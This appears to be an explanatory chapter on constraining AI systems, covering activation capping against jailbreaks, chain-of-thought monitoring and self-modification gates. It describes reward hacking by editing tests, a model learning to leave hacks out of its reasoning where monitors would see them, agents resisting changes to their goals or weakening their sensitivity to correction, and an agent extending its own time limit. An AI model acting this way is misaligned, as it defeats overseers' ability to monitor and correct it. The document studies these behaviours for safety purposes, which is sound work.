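Activation capping keeps the projection onto the axis from falling below a threshold τ. Despite the name, it sets a minimum. At each capped layer, a program replaces the activation as follows:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the projection is already at or above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the update adds exactly the missing amount in the direction of v. With v = (1, 0) and τ = 3:

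| Activation before | Projection | min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0) | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 1 | −2 | (3, 4) |
| (1, −4) | 1 | −2 | (3, −4) |
| (5, 4) | 5 | 0 | (5, 4) |

The second number stays the same in every row because the update doesn't change anything that the network represents off the axis, such as the topic or the grammar of the sentence. Steering by 2 would give the same result in the first two rows but would also move (5, 4) to (7, 4).

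The formula works only if v has length 1. With v = (2, 0), the update would raise the projection of (1, 4) from 2 to 6, twice the threshold.

A program can overwrite a number immediately, so every activation is viable with respect to this limit. However, the clamp guarantees the limit only at the layer where it acts. The next layer adds its own output, which may push the projection below τ again. Lu and colleagues had to cap several neighboring layers together to get a useful effect.

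To choose τ, they tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections of the answers they had already collected. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. It is also close to the average projection of the assistant's own answers. If those answers are spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below the threshold, and the cap alters those too.

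### Results on jailbreaks and benchmarks

Lu and colleagues tested the cap on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with a character likely to answer it. The three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of such questions without a jailbreak, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with one. A language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched a human evaluator's on 91.6% of 200 samples.

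The researchers reported capping results for two of the models. In Qwen they capped layers 46 to 53 of 64, and in Llama layers 56 to 71 of 80. They checked whether the cap reduced capability using benchmarks of instruction following (541 problems), general knowledge (1,400), mathematics (1,000) and emotional intelligence (171).

The best settings cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark performance, and some settings slightly raised a few scores. This is a large effect for a change to one direction in a few layers, but many jailbreaks still work. A 60% cut reduces jailbreak success rates of 65–89% to about 26–36%. At a 30% success rate, someone who makes three independent attempts has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once.

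The result may also somewhat overstate the benefit, which could be smaller on new prompts. Lu and colleagues compared many combinations of layers and thresholds and chose the best by their scores on these tests, much as researchers tuned the weight of a side-effect penalty to each gridworld.

They then replayed several longer conversations with the chosen settings. In one, a jailbreak told Qwen to be a broker of inside information. The capped model still took on the role, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. In another, a simulated user in distress told Llama they wanted to leave the world behind. The uncapped model endorsed the idea, while the capped model recognized the distress and encouraged the user to seek contact with other people. These are single cases, but the second suggests that the cap can help when nobody is attacking the model.

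### How well the axis stands in for safety

The cap limits a projection, which a program can compute exactly. Treating that projection as a measure of whether the model is "acting as an assistant" is an interpretation, and concluding that the model is "safe" requires a further inference.

Lu and colleagues measured how closely the projection tracks harm. They began 2,750 conversations by giving a model a role and an unrelated question, then followed each with 440 different harmful questions. The model's position on the axis after its first answer correlated with the rate of harmful answers at r = 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

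The roles "angel" and "demon" show why the correlation isn't higher. They lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Suppose, for illustration, that (1, 4) in the table above is the angel and (1, −4) the demon. The cap moves them to (3, 4) and (3, −4). This makes both more like the assistant but doesn't change the second number, which distinguishes good intentions from bad ones.

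The moderate correlation does not settle whether the cap is useful, however. A floor works if the activations above it are safe, even if those below it include angels as well as demons, because raising an angel's activation only makes it lose some of its character. Lu and colleagues found that activations near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. But those activations arose without clamping, from harmless roles and ordinary questions. Raising one component of a demon's activation may create a combination that the network never produces on its own, so the finding does not show that the clamped activation is safe. The 60% cut is better evidence because it comes from activations that the program had clamped.

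Most of the variation in the network's activations also lies outside the space of characters. Lu and colleagues measured activations on 18,777 answers from real chats and found that the main directions along which characters differ explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers. A harmful instruction given in a consultant's calm voice may not look unusual on the axis.

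Even the character at the safe end is hard to define. When Lu and colleagues steered versions of the models that had no assistant training in the same direction, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The assistant seems to inherit much of its character from human professions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), which uses the axis to explain how models drift in long conversations, also recounts an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that developers never coherently defined the assistant. On this view, the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, and a model fills in the gaps with patterns from its training data. A cap that keeps a model close to this character also preserves any flaws it has.

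### The cap in other languages

Lu and colleagues computed their axis and threshold from English text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure for Qwen in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the published one, about the same as between two runs of their own procedure. This is good evidence that the axis isn't an artifact of the original prompts.

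The axes in the other 30 languages differed much more from the English one. The similarity averaged 0.743, ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and tended to be lower for languages with less text on the web. Two separate runs in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap.

The angle between two axes determines how much a push along one moves an activation along the other. If a cap raises an activation by 2 units along the English axis, it also raises it by 2 × 0.911 ≈ 1.8 units along the Spanish axis, but by only 2 × 0.378 ≈ 0.8 units along the Swahili axis.

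The threshold transferred even less well than the direction. For each language, Yoo and colleagues took the model's average activation when it answered normally and compared its projection with the English threshold. Only English was above it. In all 30 other languages the cap would alter the model's ordinary state, with the largest changes in the languages with the least text. Unlike a limit on a robot's joint, this cap applies to a variable whose normal range depends on the language of the conversation.

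This finding shows that the cap would intervene too often, but it doesn't show that the interventions would make the answers worse. The steering results are more encouraging. Yoo and colleagues combined 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages with a jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the requests. Strong steering toward the assistant reduced this to 22.9%, and the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. When the researchers steered away from the assistant, a language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than the English axis.

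Chinese was an exception to the trend. It is among the best-represented languages on the web, but its axis had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one. "Adherence" was one of the words most associated with the assistant end of the Chinese axis. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese assistant may be defined partly by following rules, since Qwen models decline politically sensitive questions in Chinese or answer them falsely. If so, a cap on the Chinese axis might keep the model closer to censorship as well as helpfulness.

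Most of these results come from one model. Another model translated all the prompts, and no native speakers checked the translations. But Yoo and colleagues found the same trends in Gemma and Llama, for both the direction of the axis and the model's usual position on it.

Lu and colleagues wrote that using such interventions in production is an open challenge. Anthropic, the AI company where some of them work, has released a public demonstration with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia that lets people watch a model's activations move along the axis.

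### Clamping a state and training against a reading of it

A clamp acts while the network runs and leaves its weights alone. Developers can also use the same measurement during training, for example by minimizing

task loss + λ·max(τ − ⟨h, v⟩, 0)

Training then adjusts the weights until the projection rarely falls below τ. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses the same threshold as part of the loss during training and as a clamp when steering the model later. The threshold applies to the cosine similarity between an activation and a direction for coherent English. The researchers recorded this similarity while a model described a concept in coherent English and again while it acted the concept out, then set the threshold midway between the tails of the two ranges.

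The two uses can fail differently. Lu and colleagues measured the direction v on a network whose weights then stayed fixed, so v still represents whatever it represented when they measured it. Because the weights don't adapt to the clamp, the clamp doesn't train the network to represent a character in some other way.

Training changes the weights, which may change what v represents. Suppose the first number is low when the network plays harmful characters. Training can reduce the penalty by making the network stop playing them, or by raising the first number and representing the same characters in the second. Both changes lower the penalty equally, so the result depends on which one training finds first. A clamp could create the same problem if developers kept training the model with it in place, since training would reinforce any change that worked around the clamp and improved the task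 score.

In exchange, training puts the limit into the weights, so it needs no extra program at run time. A clamp has to run with every copy of the model, and anyone who holds the weights can leave it out.

### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

People can read a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, without first finding directions in its activations. Developers use it to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as editing the tests its program is supposed to pass.

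In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite it as an example of why Google does not penalize a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

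| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, by frequency of hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who saw only the first row would have concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. This comparison is only about what the model wrote, not how often it hacked, so the 26% rise may have another cause, such as the model discovering more shortcuts as training went on.

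The table also suggests that the 61% overstates how much open hacking declined. Suppose the number of hacks rose in line with the features in the second row, from 100 to 126. The model would then have mentioned about 89 of them in its reasoning at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of only 10%. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. On these assumptions, the model mostly came to use fewer of the telltale words when it discussed a hack.

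To see how a penalty can have this effect, suppose an honest attempt solves the task 60% of the time, a shortcut always gets full marks, and the penalty is 0.5 whenever the reasoning reveals a shortcut.

| What the model does | Average task score | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention | 1 | 0 | 1 |

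Reinforcement learning makes better-rewarded behavior more frequent. Without the penalty, open and silent shortcuts both earn a reward of 1, so training doesn't favor silent ones. With the penalty, an honest attempt earns more than an open shortcut, but a silent shortcut earns more than either. Silent shortcuts can therefore become more common without the model planning to deceive anyone. In Google's run, the model already left 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned, and training only had to make this more frequent.

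A penalty based only on the solution would treat both shortcuts the same. But the developer would then have to recognize shortcuts without reading the reasoning, and developers want to read the reasoning largely because that is difficult. The accidental penalty also made hacks harder to detect from the reasoning. A monitor that catches a hack only if the reasoning mentions it could have caught at most 88.8% of the hacks at the start of the run and at most 63.6% at the end.

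OpenAI had already argued against putting reinforcement learning pressure on the chain of thought, a position that came up in *Scaling "Thinking"*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Google's numbers measure the effect of that pressure in a run that nobody had set up to test it. The run also shows how a developer can apply such pressure by mistake, by letting a grader see text it was not supposed to grade.

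### Whether written reasoning is internal state

Under Sutton and Barto's control rule, written reasoning belongs to the agent, like the notes file in the earlier example, because the model can write anything there. It also serves as memory. A standard language model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Given the weights, the text so far determines every activation the network computes from it. Anything the model carries from one step of its reasoning to the next therefore has to pass through the text.

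A person cannot necessarily read a model's internal state from its written reasoning. Two drafts of the same argument that differ only in wording could produce activations that lead to different answers. The ordinary meaning of the words also may not match their role in the computation. For example, a model could write "let me check the tests" before running them or before rewriting them.

Written reasoning thus serves both as working memory and as a report. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes work by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind which found that written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A model that has to work through a long calculation to find a shortcut can't easily leave the calculation out. But if the shortcut is simple, such as returning the expected answer directly, the model can use it without mentioning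 it and get the same score. This may explain why the model in Google's run talked about hacking much less but kept doing it.

Models also differ in how well they can control their own chain of thought. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all other current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability. A model with this ability could more easily keep a forbidden subject out of its reasoning and still do the task. Nobody measured it when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

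## Limits on how an agent may change itself

Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own code, weights, learning rule or rule for accepting changes. An agent can make such changes if it can write code, edit files or start training runs. Self-modification is harder to limit than a joint's speed or a token budget because an agent can use it to change the limits themselves. For example, an agent with write access to the program that sets its token budget can raise that budget.

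### What an agent can change

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) divides a learning agent into five parts that the agent might modify, and illustrates each part with an example for a coding agent built on a language model.

| Part | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Learning rule | Test and repair each program instead of writing it in one pass |
| Representation, the set of rules it can express | Add a memory of code templates |
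| Architecture | Add a planner or a verifier |
| Computing substrate | Move to a different execution environment |
| Gate, the procedure that accepts or rejects changes | Revise which edits are worth trying |

An agent might also change its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models changes to an agent's goals and to its policy. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a change of policy in this model, because a policy already determines how the agent responds to everything it might experience. A robot that learns by a fixed rule therefore follows one policy throughout.

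### A full ban

The strictest limit is to allow no self-modification. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes Yudkowsky's version, in which the first AI powerful enough to have a decisive effect on the world would consist of algorithms that people understand and would not extensively modify itself. Its advantage might come from running on a very large computing cluster, while people continuously monitored its processes and the problems it was working on.

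A ban on self-improvement makes monitoring easier because what people learn about the agent's algorithm stays true, but the developers give up whatever the agent could have gained by improving itself. Nobody knows how large that gain would be, so it is unclear whether such an agent could reach a given level of ability before less cautious competitors do.

Intending to build such an agent doesn't guarantee success. The entry compares the agent to people, who cannot rewire their brains but built calculators to do arithmetic differently. Likewise, an agent that would do better with another way of reasoning might build an outside program that reasons that way. Constant supervision would catch most such attempts but might miss some.

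It is also unclear what the ban covers. A commenter under the entry sees no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design. Someone replying concedes that a network in training improves itself in a sense, and draws the line at changes after which people no longer understand what is going on. That criterion makes the ban much harder to check. A program can verify that a code file is unchanged by comparing it with a stored copy, but whether people still understand the system is a matter of interpretation.

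A commenter under *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on self-modifying agents, prefers a middle option between banning self-modification and leaving it unrestricted. The learning algorithm would have a fixed upper level that the agent cannot alter, while everything below it could become very capable. Most of the gates in the rest of this section depend on a fixed part like this.

### Whether an agent would change its own goals

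A ban on self-modification would be easier to enforce if the agent had no reason to break it. Everitt and colleagues found that whether an agent has such a reason depends on how it evaluates the future.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes, with one that always returns 1. In their model, the agent chooses a move and its next utility function together, and values the choice as

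value = E[u + γ · value of what follows]

where u is the utility of the step and γ the discount factor. Three kinds of agent differ in which utility function they apply to the future and in whether they predict that their own choices will change.

Suppose γ = 0.9, an agent that plays chess well earns 0.5 per step on average, and an agent that no longer has any reason to win earns 0.1. A constant reward of r per step is worth r/(1 − γ) = 10r in total.

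| Agent | Scores the future with | Predicts that later moves come from | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goal | Its present policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its modified policy | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because every position is perfect by its new standard. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it predicts that it will go on playing as before, and it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that its successor would play badly, and it scores those games by its current standard. If it keeps its goal, it gets 0.5 for the present move and 0.9 × 1 for the rest, so it doesn't make the change.

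Everitt and colleagues proved the general versions of all three results. Every policy the realistic agent may switch to is as good as its original policy, judged by its original goal, in every situation the agent actually reaches. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof for an agent that changes itself only if it strictly gains. The newer theorem also covers an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily.

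This kind of limit works through the agent's own evaluation and needs no separate gate. The designer also doesn't have to penalize self-modification, which would discourage useful changes such as faster code. But the theorem assumes the agent can predict what each modification will do to it. It also covers only changes to the agent, so a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chess program that sends its rewards.

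A serious drawback of this result is that mistakes in the agent's original goal are hard to correct. If the designers want to replace the goal, a realistic agent will resist for the same reason that it refuses the bug. If the goal is supposed to improve as the agent learns what people want, the agent has a reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

Goal preservation may also discourage an agent from improving its abilities. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that an AI has much the same reasons as people to fear more capable systems, including its own improved successor, and concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most models assume. This restraint would presumably weaken if the agent found a reliable way to check what its successor would do.

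### Proof before change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also has a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and the utility it should maximize. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording an observed part of the machine's own state, so that no invalid step gets in. The machine runs a rewrite once it has proved the target theorem:

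utility of switching now > utility of continuing to search

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later. Suppose the machine earns 1 per step and has 1,000 steps left. It finds a rewrite that would earn 2 per step but delete the proof searcher, so switching is worth 2,000. If the searcher would take another 100 steps to find a rewrite that earns 3 per step, waiting is worth 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800, so the machine should wait. If the first rewrite keeps the searcher running at the same speed, switching is worth 200 + 2,700 = 2,900, so the machine should switch at once.

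Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent. The machine doesn't have to compute these utilities exactly. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, it may be enough to prove that the change will save more time over the machine's life than it takes to make.

A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. People routinely adopt software updates and new training methods on the evidence of tests, which weakens Schmidhuber's argument that this limit is acceptable because people can't do much without a proof either. The machine can also prove that a harmful rewrite is useful if one of its axioms about the environment is wrong.

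### The Löbian obstacle

Proving safety is particularly difficult when an agent has to approve a successor that will also act on proofs. Suppose the successor uses the same axioms and takes an action only after proving it safe. To trust the successor in general, the agent would have to prove, for every action, "if my successor proves this action safe, then it is safe". Löb's theorem rules this out, because a proof system that trusts itself about a statement can immediately prove that statement (*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, 2022). An agent that proved the sentence for every action could therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the agent cannot even affirm the soundness of its reasoning before the modification, and suggests restricting which parts of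 its code the agent may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves, and presents two logics that avoid the problem.

The obstacle doesn't block every rewrite. For example, an agent can prove that a faster subroutine gives the same outputs as the old one without proving that its own reasoning is sound. Researchers also look for properties that "tile", which *Seeking Collaborators* defines as properties that survive every self-modification when both the agent and its successor have them.

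### Statistical evidence before change

A gate can also accept a change based on test results. The tests are noisy, so some useless changes will pass, and the risk grows with the number of attempts. If a gate wrongly accepts 5% of useless changes and the agent proposes 40 of them, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead share one error allowance among all attempts. Let U be the expected score on a fixed evaluation. Before attempt k, the gate freezes the current system and the candidate, sets aside an allowance αₖ, and collects fresh data on both. If the candidate is no better than the current system, the chance of accepting it must be at most αₖ. The chance that at least one of several mistakes happens is never greater than the sum of their chances, so

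P(ever accepting a non-improvement) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

where δ is the level that the operator chose. The attempts don't have to be independent of each other, and later candidates may build on earlier ones.

One allocation for δ = 5% is αₖ = 0.05/[k(k + 1)].

| Attempt | Allowance | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.833% | 3.333% |
| 3 | 0.417% | 3.75% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 4% |
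| 9 | 0.056% | 4.5% |
| 99 | 0.0005% | 4.95% |

The allowances never total more than 5%. The kth attempt gets 0.05/[k(k + 1)], which equals 0.05 × [1/k − 1/(k + 1)]. When these terms are added, the second fraction in each cancels the first fraction in the next, which leaves 0.05 × [1 − 1/(n + 1)] after n attempts. Failed attempts also use up their allowance, and the agent can't recover it by restarting the count.

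Later candidates need stronger evidence. With a simple test on n paired scores between 0 and 1, the gate accepts a candidate if its average gain exceeds √(2 ln(1/αₖ)/n). For 10,000 pairs, this threshold is 2.7 percentage points on the first attempt, 3.9 on the tenth and 4.9 on the hundredth. If a fixed bound also limits how strongly the evidence from one attempt can favor a candidate, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, however long the agent runs.

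Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a program that computes integrals numerically. Each change altered how finely the program divided the range of integration. They scored the program by the share of 36 integrals it computed accurately enough. They ran each method 2,000 times for 40 rounds.

| Method | Runs that accepted a non-improvement | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
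| Separate 5% limit for each test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Shared 5% allowance | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Careful testing prevented bad changes here, but sharing one allowance across tests was no better than setting a separate limit for each. With a stricter accuracy standard, even quick screening made no mistakes and matched the gate's final score using less than a third of the resources.

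In four simulated settings with beneficial, useless and harmful changes, the shared allowance reduced the proportion of runs with a mistake from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. But almost all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect, and the stricter gate also rejected useful changes. Its final score was lower in all four settings, and it needed more data. An operator therefore gives up some improvements in exchange for the guarantee, which makes sense mainly where a wrong change would have serious consequences.

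The gate was also tested on two candidate changes to an image classifier. The first gained 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the gate accepted it. The second had gained 0.43 points on the development data but did 0.016 points worse than its parent on fresh data, and the gate rejected it. This shows that the procedure works from proposal to installation, but two attempts are too few to show how often it makes mistakes.

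The guarantee covers only the chosen score. A candidate can raise the average and still fail badly in rare cases, and the calculation no longer holds if the evaluation changes. The evaluator, the test data and the record of used allowances must also stay outside the agent's reach. The AI Scientist could extend its time limit because the limit was apparently in a file it had been asked to edit. Similarly, an agent that could edit its own error record could accept any candidate.

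### A cap on capacity

A change can improve the agent's results on its present data and still make it worse at learning from new data. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes, positive and negative. It computes a polynomial in x and uses the sign of the result:

class of x = sign(w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_d·x^d)

The agent learns the weights w from examples. It can also modify itself by switching to another method of finding the weights, or by raising the degree d.

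The standard measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. With d = 1, the polynomial is a straight line that changes sign at most once. It can give two points any labels, but it can't label three points in a row positive, negative, positive. A parabola can do this because it can change sign twice. In general, polynomials of degree d have capacity d + 1.

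Suppose the agent has ten examples at different points. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit them perfectly even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent has found a real pattern. If the agent raises the degree whenever this improves its fit to recent data, each increase makes the fit better but also makes it weaker evidence of how well the agent will predict new cases. Changing how the agent finds the weights doesn't cause this problem because the set of possible rules stays the same.

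Wang and colleagues proved that the agent keeps its general guarantee of learning if and only if the capacity of everything it can reach stays bounded:

VC(all rules reachable through self-modification) ≤ K, for some finite K

The guarantee is that a certain number of examples, the same for every distribution of data, is enough to come close to the best available rule with high probability. The bound on capacity has to apply to all the reachable rules taken together. The polynomials of any one degree have finite capacity, but if the agent can keep raising the degree, the polynomials of all degrees together have infinite capacity.

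The "if" half of the theorem applies standard learning theory to this collection. The "only if" half holds because, with infinite capacity, for any fixed number of examples there is some distribution on which the agent fails, though it may still do well on the data it meets. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do far better than such worst-case guarantees predict. Another of their theorems, in which an agent keeps expanding until learning fails, assumes that the agent's utility directly rewards extra capacity. Without that reward, an agent with a fixed set of examples may stop expanding once it fits them all.

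### The two gates

To keep an agent within the bound, Wang and colleagues require each change to pass two gates. The validation gate accepts a change only if

new error ≤ old error − (2ε + τ)

where both errors come from separate validation data, ε is the largest likely gap between a measured error and the true one, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. The capacity gate requires the new set of rules to lie within a fixed family of capacity at most K(m), where m is the number of training examples.

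Suppose ε is 0.02, τ is 0.01 and the present rule has a measured error of 0.20. A candidate rule must then have a measured error of 0.15 or less. In the worst case, the old rule's true error is 0.18 and the new rule's is 0.17, which is still an improvement of τ. The margin also limits the number of changes. If the true error starts at 0.20 and the best rule in the family has an error of 0.10, the agent can make at most ten changes.

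The capacity gate makes ε meaningful. Up to a constant factor, ε is √[(K + ln(1/δ))/n] for n validation examples and a failure probability δ. A larger K requires a larger margin or more data, and with unlimited capacity no finite margin is enough. The agent can reuse the validation data for many changes only if the designer fixed the family and the thresholds before anyone looked at the data.

The results depend on several assumptions:

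- The examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and the training and validation data are independent of each other.
- The loss, the penalty for a wrong answer, is bounded.
- The measure of capacity supports the standard learning guarantees, and any formula used to estimate it covers all reachable rules together.
- The agent changes one of its five parts at a time, unless the cap covers the combined effect of several changes.
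- The computing substrate can still run any ordinary program, and the guarantees concern the number of examples, not computing time.

An agent that acts in the world easily breaks the first assumption. When a warehouse robot changes its route, for example, it also changes which people and obstacles it meets. The last assumption also matters. To learn a rule such as "is x at least k?", where k can be any whole number, an agent has to store k. This family of rules has a capacity of only 1, but Wang and colleagues prove that an agent loses the guarantee if it moves to a machine with a fixed, finite number of memory states.

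The agent must not be free to modify the gate either, because an agent that benefits from more capacity would also benefit from a weaker gate. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the same capacity bound. They acknowledge that the last option needs a second gate to check the first, and they do not claim to solve this regress.

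### Remaining teachable

Wang, Dorchen and Jin later turned this concern about learning into a definition of safety. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that tests of present behavior are not enough for an agent that can change how it learns. The agent should also be teachable, meaning that after any permitted series of self-modifications, people can still correct it and the correction carries over to new cases.

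An agent that learns from task reward and human correction could, over time, edit its learning rule so that correction counts for less. If the weight on correction falls from 1 to 0.01, the same correction changes the agent a hundredth as much. The agent may still pass every test of its present behavior, and its learning program still runs. It could also become hard to correct by losing the concepts that a correction refers to, or by adopting a gate that rejects changes meant to restore its sensitivity to correction.

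In a small study, two learners trained on a simulated classification task. One stopped when the sum of its step sizes reached 2.40, and the other continued to 5.76. Both then received the same limited correction.

| Measure | Stopped at the cap | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
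| Accuracy after correction, on held-out data | 0.6294 ± 0.0436 | 0.6199 ± 0.0408 |
| Gain from the correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |
| Gain per unit of change in the weights | 0.0796 ± 0.0520 | 0.0610 ± 0.0390 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that accuracy hardly changed while the gain from correction fell by about 12%, but that drop is a difference of 0.0006 between two averages with spreads of more than 0.003, so the averages don't establish that the gain fell. Paired comparisons within each run might show a more consistent decline. Subtracting the gains from the accuracies after correction suggests that the second learner was already about 0.9 percentage points less accurate on this data before correction, which accounts for nearly all of the final gap.

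More importantly, neither learner modified itself. The researchers kept the model fixed and trained one copy for longer, so the study is about overtraining. Wang and colleagues present it only as a toy illustration. The case for teachability therefore rests on the plausible argument that a test of present behavior doesn't measure how an agent will respond to future correction. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent even has a reason to pass such tests while resisting a change of goals.

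Some critics would consider hard limits on actions safer than relying on future correction. Wang and colleagues agree that such limits are necessary, but point out that the limits don't preserve anyone's ability to teach the agent when rules or circumstances change. They propose a third condition for accepting a self-modification. A test applies a fixed batch of corrections before and after each change and measures their effect, and the gate rejects the change if the effect falls below a set minimum. They would also reserve some of the agent's capacity for correction, which would somewhat reduce its performance.

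An agent doesn't always need to remain teachable to be right. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) considers an agent that learns a yes-or-no rule from a teacher who never errs. In one example, the answer is yes when certain digits, chosen from a number's last three binary digits, have an odd sum. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and hears no, yes, yes. Two rules fit these answers: "the last two digits have an odd sum" and "the third digit from the right is 1". Asking about 1 would separate them, because the first rule gives yes and the second gives no. If the agent had asked about 3, 5 and 1 instead, the three answers would have determined all future ones, and it would no longer have needed the teacher.

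This works because the agent knows in advance which rules are possible. Lu proves that no general method can derive the necessary information from arbitrary programs. The rule also has to stay the same. If people later change what they want from an agent, it needs to be teachable even if it learned its first task perfectly.

### What running systems modify

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts current self-improving systems by the layer they change. Some revise only their prompts, and others build a library of skills or adjust their weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further and rewrites its scaffolding, the code around a language model that tells it when to plan, test or call a tool. It also keeps an archive of the agents it produces.

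The Darwin Gödel Machine tests modified agents on benchmarks that people designed and uses the results to guide its search. Despite its name, it doesn't prove that a change is useful. Zhang and colleagues find that practical systems have generally replaced proof with tests or statistical estimates. They also prove that no program can decide for every change whether it is an improvement.

Outside tests also give the systems information they struggled to generate themselves. Self-Refine, an early method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, stopped producing improvements after a few rounds. Models that revised their reasoning without outside feedback often performed worse afterward.

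A benchmark has the same weakness as the ten examples in the polynomial problem. Wang and colleagues warn that a coding agent's series of edits can overfit a visible set of tests. Each edit can look justified while the range of programs the agent can reach grows faster than the evidence. A benchmark score alone doesn't set a shared error allowance or limit capacity.

Some newer systems change how they judge improvement. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well an agent's whole line of descendants will do, so it can keep a change that doesn't help immediately. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets its evaluators evolve along with its agents, but keeps the standard stable within each period. In Wu and colleagues' scheme, a change of evaluator needs its own justification, because evidence gathered under the old standard doesn't show that the new one is good.

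## Which constraints can be checked

A common argument for internal constraints is that they are easier to check than outcome constraints, and the theory of computation supplies a clear example. We can find out whether a program stops within 1,000 steps on a given input by running it for 1,000 steps. Running it may not settle whether it ever stops, because a program still running after a million steps could be about to finish or could run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this second question correctly for every program.

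### Rice's theorem

Some properties of a program depend only on what it returns for each input, such as "returns the square of its input". In 1951 Henry Rice proved that any such property is undecidable unless every program has it or none does. Undecidable means that no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

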